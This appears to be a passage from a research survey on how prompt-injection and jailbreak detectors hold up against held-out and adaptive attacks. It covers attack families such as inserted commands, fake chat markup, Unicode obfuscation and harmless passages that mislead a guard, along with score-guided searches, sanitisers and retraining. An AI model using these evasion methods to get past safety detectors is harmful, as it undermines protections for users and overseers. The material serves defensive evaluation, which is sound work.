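Khan and P wrote 67 attacks in 13 families and applied each one to 566 synthetic items. They used four families to build defences and held out the other nine. The table gives success rates against the released version of Laya, counting only items that Laya answers correctly without an attack.

| Attack family | Use | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to choose an option | Building | 49.6% |
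| Option name inserted as if it were the answer | Building | 47.1% |
| Character noise | Building | 22.8% |
| Neutral boilerplate | Building | 18.6% |
| Commands in new wording | Held out | 59.3% |
| Imitation chat markup or model output | Held out | 60.3% |
| Claims that somebody has confirmed the answer | Held out | 62.5% |
| Sentences added to an option's description | Held out | 2.1% |
| Decoy options | Held out | 24.2% |
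| Other Unicode changes | Held out | 36.2% |
| Disguised commands | Held out | 29.0% |
| Boilerplate that names an option | Held out | 38.1% |
| Other neutral boilerplate | Held out | 16.9% |

An attack that uses character noise, Unicode changes or neutral boilerplate succeeds if Laya no longer gives the right answer. Attacks from the other families succeed only if Laya picks the option the attacker chose.

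The commands seem to work because the released model matches words in the message with the names of the options, whatever the sentence around them means. Among the control sentences, a command that named no option changed the answer to the attacker's choice on only 5.2% of items. A harmless mention of that option's name did so on 40.4%, and a sentence saying that the option was wrong did so on 31.9%.

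Character changes work differently. Khan and P also fine-tuned a version of Laya on 2,818 examples, and this version lost 72% of its right answers under the most extreme use of invisible characters. Across 16 kinds of character change, it tended to lose more right answers the more the change increased the number of tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.96. It lost 2.6% under a change that left the tokens almost intact.

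### Cleaning rules based on four families

A sanitiser is a program that cleans a text before the model reads it. It resembles the canonicaliser for the Polish detector but may also delete whole sentences. Khan and P wrote one using only the four building families. It reversed some character changes and dropped sentences that matched a list of suspicious phrases. They recorded a digital fingerprint of its code before they had any results on the held-out families, so they could later show that they hadn't adjusted it.

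They also wrote a broader sanitiser with all 13 mutation families in mind. Its results are therefore not a fair held-out test, but they show how much it matters whether a sanitiser's author knows the mutations in advance. The table gives attack success rates against the fine-tuned version of Laya.

| Attacks | No sanitiser | Based on four families | Written with all families in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
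| Commands and option names (building) | 22.9% | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| New commands, imitation output and claims | 36.8% | 27.0% | 15.5% |
| Other Unicode changes | 34.9% | 23.7% | 1.5% |
| Disguised commands | 15.5% | 11.3% | 15.5% |
| Held-out boilerplate, both families | 21.6% | 21.4% | 26.6% |

The sanitiser based on four families cut the success of familiar inserted sentences by 72%, but cut the success of held-out ones by only 27%. A list of phrases matches only some of the many ways attackers can reword a sentence. But Unicode is a finite standard, so an author who thinks of invisible and look-alike characters in general can write rules for nearly all of them. Neither sanitiser lowered accuracy on unattacked items.

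### The transfer matrix

To test retraining, Khan and P fine-tuned six copies of the released model on the same 2,818 examples plus 761 more. For the control, the additional examples were unchanged copies of existing ones. For the other five models, they added attacks to those copies, drawn from either one building family or all four in turn. The table shows how far each model's attack success rate fell below the control's, in percentage points. A negative number means the added attacks made the model easier to attack.

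| Attacks in the test | Control's rate | Trained on commands | Trained on option names | Trained on character noise | Trained on boilerplate | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands and option names | 21.3% | 20.0 | 19.2 | 3.3 | 11.5 | 19.6 |
| Character noise and boilerplate | 16.6% | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| New commands, imitation output and claims | 34.3% | 30.0 | 29.1 | 4.5 | 15.8 | 30.0 |
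| Descriptions and decoys | 5.2% | 3.6 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Disguised commands and boilerplate with option names | 16.5% | 9.6 | 11.1 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| Other Unicode changes | 34.7% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Other neutral boilerplate | 17.0% | −0.4 | −0.3 | −6.2 | 7.7 | 7.4 |

Protection against one family of inserted sentences carried over almost completely to the others. Training on option names cut the success rate of option-name attacks by 19.2 points, and training on commands cut it by 17.9 points, or 93% as much. Training on option names gave 87% as much protection against commands as training on commands did. The success rate of the three held-out sentence families fell from about 34% to about 4% after training on either option names or commands. Before the experiment, Khan and P had wrongly predicted that training on one family of sentences would do little to protect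 against the others.

By contrast, training on character noise cut the success rate of character-noise attacks by only 5.8 points and that of other Unicode changes by 3.7. It also made the model more likely to stop answering correctly when somebody added harmless boilerplate. The weak result on other Unicode changes is therefore not purely a failure of transfer, since the model had barely learned to cope with the noise it trained on.

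All the sentence attacks name an option, so a model that stops matching those names with words in added sentences becomes more resistant to all of them. But training on neutral boilerplate, which names no option, still cut the success of held-out sentences by 15.8 points, so this can't be the whole explanation. The model probably also learned that sentences unrelated to the rest of the message shouldn't change its answer. Neither lesson helps when an attacker alters the characters of the message itself.

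A separate check fits this account. Khan and P deleted every option name from a message and measured how much Laya's answer shifted. The size of the shift distinguished successful held-out sentence attacks from the same messages without an attack 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was no better than guessing for Unicode changes and neutral boilerplate.

Training on all four families gave no more protection against held-out sentences than training on commands alone. The four families split the same 761 examples, about 190 each, which was apparently enough for sentences. Cleaning and retraining complement each other better than the families do. Across all the character and neutral boilerplate families, attacks succeeded 16.0% of the time against the model trained on all four and 9.1% when the broader sanitiser ran in front of it. For held-out sentences, the rates were 4.1%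 and 2.4%.

The large differences are unlikely to be noise. Two training runs of one model, differing only in random seed, gave success rates 1.1 points apart on average, so a cut of 30 points is clear, but 2 or 3 points could be noise. None of the retrained models clearly lost accuracy on unattacked items. However, all six copies had seen 109 inserted instructions among the shared 2,818 examples, so inserted sentences were not completely new to any of them. Each family contains at most 12 attacks, usually five, all written by the same two people. The success rates are also averages over fixed attacks. An attacker who could pick the best of 34 held-out attacks for each item would succeed on 58% of items against the model trained on all four families, compared with 5% for the average attack.

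Laya is a small model with a narrow task, and Khan and P make no claim about models that write text. The contrast between sentence and character mutations may be weaker in a large LLM, which has been trained on far more misspelt text.

### Ten detectors on old and new prompts

Developers who use somebody else's detector usually can't retrain it with one family left out, but they can compare its results on published attacks with its results on new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) makes this comparison for ten public detectors, using 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts present a request as business, research or customer service.

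Qwen3Guard-8B, Alibaba's detector, had the highest accuracy on public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. That small drop doesn't show that it is the most robust detector, because its accuracy on public prompts was already not much better than chance.

These accuracies are also hard to compare because the two sets contain different shares of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, but only ten of the 145 new ones are. A detector that lets everything through would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a drop of about 32 points.

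The last two columns below give estimates of how many harmful prompts each detector caught in the two sets, based on Young's figures for harmful prompts overall. The estimates are ranges because the number of correct verdicts on the ten harmless new prompts is unknown.

| Detector | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
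| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's large drop remains after this correction. But LlamaGuard-3-8B, which lost 26 points of accuracy, caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, and so did the smaller Granite Guardian. Young's conclusion that every detector became substantially worse on new prompts is too strong. The drop is large for the detectors that did well on public prompts, but the weakest ones already did so poorly on those prompts that they had little room to drop.

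One possible reason is that the detectors had trained on the public prompts or close copies of them. Oblakov and colleagues found such an overlap in their own data, which makes this contamination plausible. Young considers it likely but acknowledges that the experiment can't prove it.

The new prompts may also be harder. Many public prompts ask openly for something harmful, while the new ones give a believable reason for the request. Some hardly look harmful. One asks how an organisation would detect and limit a disinformation campaign, and another comes from a customer who wants a late refund after a death in the family. A detector trained to find dangerous content has no obvious reason to flag either. Across all detectors, 96.8% of verdicts on the business prompts were wrong, which may partly reflect a disagreement about what counts as harmful.

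To separate the two explanations, a researcher could write new prompts that match the public ones in style and openness. A detector would still do worse on the new prompts if contamination were the cause, but about as well as on the public ones if difficulty were. Young's new prompts differ from the public ones in age and style, so they can't settle the question.

### Obfuscated prompts among the harmless ones

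A detector that is accurate on familiar mutations might also be close to failing on unfamiliar ones. The detector converts each prompt into an embedding and draws a boundary between the embeddings of harmless prompts and those of attacks. If some attacks lie close to harmless prompts, a small unfamiliar change could move them across the boundary.

Mashaido and Das (2026), in *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, looked for such cases. They generated 40,000 prompts from templates, in four equal classes: clean text, text with an instruction at the start, text with an instruction at the end, and obfuscated text. The obfuscated prompts combined look-alike letters, invisible characters, emoji or punctuation, and fragments of instructions. Three small language models learned to sort the prompts into these classes with 99.3% or 99.4% accuracy.

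The researchers then measured distances between embeddings in one of the models, DistilBERT. The average distance was 1.71 between two clean prompts and 24.34 between a clean prompt and an obfuscated one. But the closest clean and obfuscated prompts were only 1.02 apart, less than the average distance between clean prompts. Mashaido and Das conclude that the detector's internal representation is fragile even where it classifies prompts correctly.

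A simpler explanation also fits their figures. The average distances and their spread are about what we would expect if roughly 4% of the obfuscated prompts lay among the clean ones and the rest lay far away. The detector's error rate is 0.7% over four equal classes, so if all the errors were in the obfuscated class, it would misclassify 2.8% of that class. The misplaced prompts could therefore largely be the ones the detector gets wrong, in which case the accuracy figure already includes these errors. Some may not be proper attacks, because the script applied changes at random and may have left some prompts almost clean.

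The study also didn't hold out a family of mutations from training, so it doesn't show that detectors with such embeddings transfer badly. A researcher could test this by applying a new mutation to attacks the detector classifies correctly and checking whether those with embeddings nearest the clean prompts are the first to evade the detector.

### Three explanations and their predictions

Transfer could fail because tokenisation turns each kind of character change into different rare tokens, so training on one kind helps little with another. It could also fail because the component has learned surface cues, such as a phrase or format that happened to be common in the training attacks. Or the training data may lack the relevant family of mutations. All three explanations can be true of the same detector, but they predict different results.

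| Test | Tokenisation | Surface cues | Missing family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the original characters | Most of the loss disappears | Little change, unless the cue is a character | Helps only with changes the program can reverse |
| Train on the missing family | Slow progress | The component may learn a new cue | Most of the loss disappears |
| Use a new collection of a familiar kind of attack | Little loss | Large loss | Little loss |
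| Use harmless text with attack-like wording | No effect | Many false positives | No clear prediction |

The evidence for tokenisation is good for mutations that change characters. In Laya, the damage grew with the number of tokens, and rules that restored the characters removed nearly all of it. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a detector of AI-written text. The detector handled paraphrases well, but its detection rate fell from 100% to 59% when a fifth of the characters were replaced with look-alike characters.

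A component may also be unable to read the text at all. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested probes, which classify a prompt from the LLM's internal state, on five ciphers. Without adaptation, the probes did little better than chance. The paper attributes this to the LLM being unable to interpret the ciphers, so its internal state contained nothing useful for the probes.

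Tokenisation can't explain failures on ordinary words, though. Of the altered requests, the detector by Oblakov and colleagues most often missed the informal rewordings, which contain hardly any unusual tokens.

Surface cues are a better explanation for such cases. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful requests, jailbreaks and injections, using 18 public datasets. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, a random attack scored higher than a random harmless prompt 99.6% of the time. When Fomin left one dataset out of training at a time and tested on it, the figure fell to 91.2%. Leaving out every dataset with the same kind of attack lowered it by only another 2.8 points, so most of the loss came from the change of dataset rather than the kind of attack. Harmful requests were an exception, with accuracy falling from 71.1%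 to 44.6% when the whole category was missing.

A classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Eleven of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless text, so for those, recognising the source was enough to get the right answer. In two models, 28% and 44% of the detector's 50 most influential features lost at least half their weight when some dataset was left out. But deleting all 14 of these features from one model hardly changed the result, because other features compensated, so Fomin doesn't claim that they cause the loss. Seven standard remedies, such as giving the datasets equal weight, failed to close the gap.

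Very good transfer results warrant caution. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) presents a detector for attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions. When the researchers left one of four attack families out of training at a time, the detector still caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks with no false positives. The four families have the same goal, which may make transfer easy. The harmless prompts in training and testing also came from one pool, so the detector may have partly learned to recognise that pool.

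Harmless prompts that look like attacks would help to check this. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) includes such a test, with harmless examples that contain the vocabulary of injections. A detector that relies on those words will flag these examples.

The same cue can also affect detectors differently. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, found that a statement presenting the text as a training example made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing emails it had previously flagged. The same statement made Prompt Guard 2, another of Meta's detectors, flag more injections. The two detectors had different tasks, but the result still suggests that a mutation that fails on one detector may succeed on another.

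*SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt injections, notes that adversarial training includes few encoded, altered or reworded examples. Adding them can help a great deal, as it seems to have done for Oblakov and colleagues' detector on text typed in the wrong keyboard layout. Laya's gain from character noise was small, but this may be because Khan and P added only 761 examples, while Oblakov and colleagues trained on 464,092. The wrong keyboard layout is also easier to learn than random noise because it replaces each letter with the same substitute every time.

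Leaving a topic out of training seems to hurt detection less than leaving out a mutation. Oblakov and colleagues tested three topics that had no category of their own in the training data, including military conflict and copyright. Detection was somewhat worse than for most other topics but didn't collapse. The detectors by Sharma and colleagues also worked well against jailbreak techniques left out of their training. If the training attacks are varied enough, as with the strategies in PIPETTE's attacks on agents, few new attacks may be entirely unlike those used in training.

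One experiment could test all three explanations on the same detector. Researchers would leave a character mutation and a rewording out of training, then measure how much detection drops on each compared with a control. They would then restore the original characters, add the omitted families to training in increasingly large batches, and repeat every test with attacks and harmless texts from a new source. If a few hundred examples closed the gap on the old source but not on the new one, the detector would have learned features of the old source rather than the mutation.

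## Attackers who adapt to the trained defence

Even when a test uses whole families of attacks that were absent from training, somebody wrote those attacks without seeing how the retrained component behaves. Let $s(\theta,a)$ be the chance that attack $a$ works on a component with weights $\theta$. A held-out test estimates the average of this chance over a fixed collection $Q$. An attacker who reacts to the defence looks for the highest value in the set $A$ of all possible attacks, which includes $Q$:

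$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim Q}\,[s(\theta,a)] \;\le\; \max_{a\in A}\, s(\theta,a).$$

With Laya, picking the best held-out attack for each item raised the success rate from 5% to 58%. An attacker who isn't limited to a list can do better by keeping the part of a failed payload that helped and changing the rest.

Retraining makes the attacks used in training less effective, so the best remaining attack may be one that nobody had a reason to write before. For this reason, *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a separate attacker against each defended model. By contrast, *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, assumes an attacker who gets no feedback and doesn't adapt.

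An adaptive test can prove that a defence has a weakness, but not that it has none, because the search may miss the best attack.

### What the attacker knows and sees

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access.

| Access | What the attacker sees | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The whole model, including its internal states | The attacker can calculate which changes to a payload should help |
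| Scores | Token probabilities or a detector's confidence | The attacker can tell whether a failed payload came close |
| Output only | The model's text or a detector's verdict | The attacker learns whether the payload worked |

Suppose a payload involves three choices with ten options each, and only one combination works. An attacker who sees only verdicts may need 1,000 attempts. An attacker who sees a score that rises with each correct choice can find the right options one choice at a time, in at most 30 attempts.

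*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) models adaptive attacks with the rule $N \propto 1/I$, where $N$ is the number of queries an attack needs and $I$ is the information, in bits, that each query reveals. In its experiments, showing the attacker token probabilities or the model's reasoning added about half a bit per query and cut the median number of queries for a jailbreak from thousands to tens. If the reduction was 100-fold, the rule implies that a reply showing neither revealed only about 0.005 bits.

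Attackers can sometimes use text to score their own attempts. Nasr and colleagues had an LLM read what the target agent did and grade each failed payload from 1 to 10. An agent's visible actions therefore help an attacker more than a detector's bare verdict. Visible reasoning also helps. When Kurakin and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts in every scenario when its reasoning was hidden, but in 92% when it was visible.

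What attackers know about a system's design is separate from what they see during an attack. Security researchers usually assume that attackers know how a system works, a principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 writing on ciphers. In the adaptive test in *AttriGuard* (2026), the attacker reads a description of the defence, sees which tool calls it blocked and has 200 attempts per case, but can't see the model's internal state.

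### Trained models and detectors under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported attacks on 12 published defences. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work. All their automated methods built on the best payloads found so far. One was an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which revised each payload over five rounds. Another was an evolutionary search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote promising payloads, with up to 800 queries per scenario. They checked the successful attacks by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to raise its score without breaking the defence.

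Three of the defences trained the model itself on attacks. The reinforcement learning attacker defeated StruQ in every case tested and circuit breakers on 100% of harmful requests. Against both, it scored each payload by how probable that payload made the target text, so these results depend on the attacker having access to token probabilities.

In Nasr and colleagues' tests, the evolutionary search, which worked from the agent's output, succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 96% of the time, compared with 5% for a static attack. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on the static attacks in AgentDojo. The search needed a median of 37 queries before its first success, compared with 14 against the Llama model without the training, but it still succeeded almost as often.

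The researchers also put four detectors in front of several models. The search received each detector's verdict and confidence score. It had to evade the detector and make the agent carry out the attacker's task. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Detector | Static attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Median queries to first success | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
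| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly reduced even the static attack's success, so a static test would have revealed their weakness. The static result was most misleading for PIGuard. PIGuard was also the most resistant to the search, but it roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. Many of the successful payloads resembled ordinary business messages. According to Nasr and colleagues, the detectors could not flag these without flagging many more harmless messages.

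People, as a group, did better than the search. Nasr and colleagues ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the search attacked, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This compares the whole group with a single run of the search. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

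### Do training attacks have to be optimised?

Nasr and colleagues argue that adversarial training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise. In their view, only methods that optimise new attacks during training have brought meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack they cover.

Their evidence for this comes from research on image classifiers, including work by Mądry and colleagues. It may not carry over to text, where the set of possible attacks has no clear boundary and searching for them is less reliable.

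DataSentinel, one of the 12 defences, is a detector fine-tuned to catch adaptive injections, using a min-max objective like the one behind adversarial training. The reinforcement learning attacker still bypassed it in every case, which suggests that optimisation during training isn't sufficient. This fits the second half of the claim, since the attacker could use strategies that DataSentinel's training had not covered.

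### A guard that passed its held-out test

Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, retrained Shieldstral, an open 3-billion-parameter detector, and then attacked it with a search. Its weakness was that text added to a harmful request could lead it to judge a harmless passage instead of the request.

Kanwat's remedy starts with a frozen copy of the original detector, $f_0$, which scores each part of a training text separately. The detector in training learns to give the whole text $c$ the score

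$$T = \max\{f_0(c),\ f_0(r),\ f_0(p)\},$$

where $r$ is the original request, $p$ is the added passage and $T$ is the target score. Suppose the request alone scores 0.97, the passage 0.01 and the two together 0.02. The target is 0.97, so the detector learns that the harmless passage doesn't make the request safe. The training software knows where each part begins because it assembled the attacks. The finished detector doesn't need that information.

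The training set contained 5,000 harmful and harmless texts. Each appeared once unaltered and twice with additions, nearly all of which were attacks. Another 1,250 harmless texts had similar formatting, so that the detector wouldn't learn to flag the formatting itself. Training took about 17 minutes on one graphics card.

Kanwat tested the result on attack families, wordings and added passages that did not appear in training. The table compares it with other remedies. The last column shows how often each version flagged a text with a harmless request but a harmful added passage.

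| Version | Held-out attacks succeed | Harmless formatted text flagged | Harmful passage flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 75.0% | 5.8% | 100% |
| Original, plus a list of suspicious patterns | 23.2% | 58.6% | 100% |
| Original, run on each part separately | 23.4% | 9.8% | 100% |
| Trained to match the score of the request alone | 2.1% | 5.2% | 0.8% |
| Trained to match the most harmful part | 0.8–1.6% | 5.0% | 100% |

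The last two rows show why the choice of training target matters. Both versions resisted nearly all the held-out attacks, but the one trained to copy the score of the request alone had learned to ignore anything added to the request, so an attacker could have put the harmful text there. The version given ordinary adversarial training, with each text labelled as harmful or harmless, had the same weakness and flagged only about 8% of harmful passages.

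The success rates include only requests that the detector flags when they are undisguised, and Shieldstral misses about half of undisguised harmful texts. The method also caused a larger increase in false alarms on another detector, Llama Guard 3. It cut the success rate of held-out attacks on that detector from 82.0% to 2.5%, but the detector then flagged 22.5% of harmless texts with the same additions, up from 2.4%.

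### What the search found

Kanwat then attacked the trained detector on 50 harmful requests. One attack tried 684 variants per request without feedback. Another used the detector's score to decide what to change next, with up to 300 queries per request. As a control, Kanwat ran the same guided search with harmless text alone, leaving out the structure that confused the detector about which passage to judge.

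| Attack | Original detector beaten | Trained detector beaten |
|---|---|---|
| 684 variants, no feedback | 50 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Search guided by the score | 50 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Guided search, harmless text only | 35 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

A third kind of attacker, with access to the weights, beat the trained detector on all 20 requests it tried.

In 34 of its 47 successes, the guided search used an arrangement of the text that appeared in only 162 of the 10,000 training texts with additions and in none of the held-out attacks. Kanwat had held out families, passages and wordings, but not arrangements. The rare arrangement can't be the whole explanation, because the unguided attack also varied the arrangement and beat the detector only four times. All 47 successes also used a passage from a collection of ordinary user prompts that the unguided attack didn't have.

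It is therefore unclear how much the score itself contributed. To find out, Kanwat would have had to run the same search with the same passages but give it only verdicts.

The control shows a second weakness. On 26 of the 47 requests, harmless text alone was enough to lower the score below the threshold. The original detector had this weakness too, and the new training wasn't designed to fix it. On the other 21 requests, the search needed the kind of attack that the training was meant to stop.

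Kanwat also trained a version with special markers, which no input can imitate, around the text under review. The markers made almost no difference on held-out attacks, but they reduced successes under the guided search from 47 to 34. This compares only one training run of each version.

### How realistic these attackers are

Some may object that few real attackers have unlimited computing power and can see a detector's scores. Nasr and colleagues deliberately give their attackers large resources to test whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. They don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors can defeat it in a day.

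Their search needed few queries. For every combination of model and defence, the median number of queries before the first success was 110 or less, although these medians leave out the scenarios where the search failed. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

The objection about scores is stronger for closed services, which may return only a refusal. But anyone can download Shieldstral and three of the four detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested. An attacker who knows which of these models an application uses can run a copy privately and see every score.

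Three tests from 2026 suggest that limiting feedback makes attacks harder but doesn't stop them. *CoER* (2026) gave a trained attacker at most three injections against an undefended model, Qwen3.5-9B. The attacker succeeded in 38.75% of cases with full feedback and 29.57% with none. Its success rate without feedback was about three quarters of its rate with full feedback, although it may have already learned in training much of what it would have learned from feedback.

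*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an LLM attacker that revises its strategy according to the defender's responses. In more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations, the attacker tried to extract secrets that the researchers had given the model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with their default safety settings, revealed all the secrets within ten rounds. The only defence that held was a filter in ordinary application code that checked each answer before the user saw it.

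Human attackers also succeed without privileged access, but not often. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. About 3% of the attempts worked. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Attackers who can't query the target at all face a bigger obstacle. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that the competition found significant barriers to transferring attacks between open models and the most advanced ones. Practising on an open model may therefore prepare attackers poorly for a commercial agent.

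Tests that leave out a product's other safeguards, as Wallace and colleagues did with GPT-5.6, also overstate the success of real attacks.

### What a higher cost buys

Even if a determined attacker eventually gets through, a defence can still be useful when someone is monitoring for attacks, because a small increase in the number of attempts needed can make detection much more likely. Meta-SecAlign raised the median number of queries needed for a successful attack from 14 to 37. Suppose a service has a 5% chance of noticing each failed attempt. An attacker who fails 13 times before succeeding has a 51% chance of staying unnoticed, but one who fails 36 times has only a 16% chance.

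The benefit disappears if the attacker can practise using their own account or a copy of the agent. A payload found that way may work on many victims, which spreads the effort of finding it across many attacks.

Nasr and colleagues accept part of this argument. They consider detectors useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers, as one layer of a larger defence. Kanwat's results support this, since training cut the number of successful attacks from 50 to 4 when the attack used no feedback.

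Developers can also place controls outside the model, such as rules that decide which tool calls an agent may make. These controls need adaptive tests too. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test in which the attacker knows the rules and tries to forge the labels they depend on. The test also counts how often the agent asks the user for approval, because people can be tricked into giving it.

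### Newer models under search

The strongest reply to Nasr and colleagues is that some defences developed since then survive attacks that defeated the earlier ones. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, trained Qwen3.6-27B on simple injections, most of them inserted at the start or end of the data. The model answers a prompt containing an injection, and a frozen copy of the original model then scores the same answer as if the injection had never been there. Each token $z_t$ receives the feedback

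$$A_t = \log \pi_0(z_t \mid \text{clean input}) - \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid \text{attacked input}),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the frozen copy, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and both also take the earlier tokens of the answer into account. Suppose the model answers the user's question correctly and then adds a sentence that the attacker asked for. The frozen copy has no reason to expect that sentence, so its first tokens receive strongly negative feedback, while the rest of the answer is hardly affected.

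Peng and colleagues then trained a new PISmith attacker against each version of the model and gave each attacker ten attempts on each of 1,024 examples.

| Defence | Six static attacks | Attack adapted to the prompt format | PISmith, trained on each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 5.5% | 94.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.0% | 2.3% | 61.2% |
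| SecOPD | 1.3% | 0.2% | 9.0% |

An attack labelled "adaptive" can still be a weak test. The one in the middle column was adapted only to the way the model formats its prompts, and it did worse than the static attacks against all three defences. A developer who ran only this test on Meta-SecAlign would have reported a success rate of 5.5%, when a trained attacker succeeds 94% of the time.

SecOPD's training attacks came from simple templates, so its result also counts against the claim that only optimised training attacks bring robustness. It doesn't refute the claim, because Peng and colleagues used PISmith only on text tasks. They tested tool use only with a static attack, which succeeded 4.7% of the time, whereas a genetic search in the *PIPETTE* experiments succeeded 30% of the time against a SecOPD agent with tools.

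The setup of an adaptive test can also favour the defence. In their June 2026 paper, He and colleagues set the agents to always pick the most likely token, which makes the results repeatable. Many deployed agents pick tokens partly at random, so an attacker gets a new chance each time they resend the same payload.

*TRACER* (2026), another defence that trains the model, makes a narrower claim that covers only known attacks and new wordings from the same families. The paper set this limit after stronger adaptive attacks exposed remaining weaknesses.

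Models from the large developers have also improved. Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a detector in all the AgentDojo scenarios they used, and in half of them within 13 queries. Kurakin and colleagues tested Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Google's additional defences switched on, in 80 scenarios from the same benchmark. An existing open-source attack succeeded in two of them, and their own method succeeded in six within 25 queries. Their attacker in this test was GLM-5.3, an open model, and a stronger one might have done better.

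The same Gemini 3.6 Flash withstood 150 attempts in only 3% of the scenarios that Kurakin and colleagues designed themselves, without the additional defences and with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker. The attacker's goals in those scenarios are harmless tool calls, whereas AgentDojo's are malicious, so part of the improvement on AgentDojo may come from models recognising harmful actions rather than ignoring planted instructions. The additional defences and weaker attacker in the AgentDojo test could also explain some of the difference.

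The choice of attacker changes the results for nearly every model. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model withstood 150 attempts.

| Model under attack | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 11% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 70% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% |
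| Kimi K3 | 9% | 7% | 5% |

Kurakin and colleagues suspect that models that are better at other kinds of hacking are also better at injection. Argon is the best of their attackers at both. The link is weak among the others, since GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on a hacking benchmark but was only slightly better at attacking Argon.

A good result in an adaptive test can become outdated even if the defence stays the same. Gemini 3.7 Flash looked fairly robust against attacks from Gemini 3.6 Flash, but not against attacks from Argon. Developers need to repeat these tests whenever a stronger attacker becomes available.

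## Retraining after a new attack appears

When resistance doesn't carry over to a new kind of attack, as with Laya and unfamiliar Unicode changes, the developer can still respond once the attack appears. The developer collects one or a few examples, generates many mutants of them, retrains a detector or model, and releases the update after checking that nothing else has become worse. Protection then depends on how quickly the developer can do this, as well as on robustness.

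### One example and a thousand mutants

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on models that are now old. It covered six jailbreak strategies, including ciphers, very long prompts full of examples, and conversations that approach a forbidden topic gradually. For each strategy, it tested attacks of the same kind as the example attacks and attacks of an unseen variant, such as a different cipher. The harmful requests in the test sets did not appear in the training set.

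An LLM read a successful attack, summarised its strategy and wrote a new attack that used the same strategy for a different harmful goal. It made 1,000 attempts per strategy. Some of the results were no longer attacks; one was a request for instructions to build an emergency warning device from household items.

Five defences used the mutated attacks. One used text patterns written to match them, one used a simple classifier trained on embeddings, one put the five most similar attacks into the detector's prompt, and one added a reminder to the user's message. The fifth, which worked best, fine-tuned the detector, Llama Guard 2. After one example of each attack strategy, fine-tuning cut the average attack success rate more than 240-fold on the same kinds of attack and more than 15-fold on the unseen variants. Text patterns also worked well on the same kinds of attack but did much worse on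 the variants.

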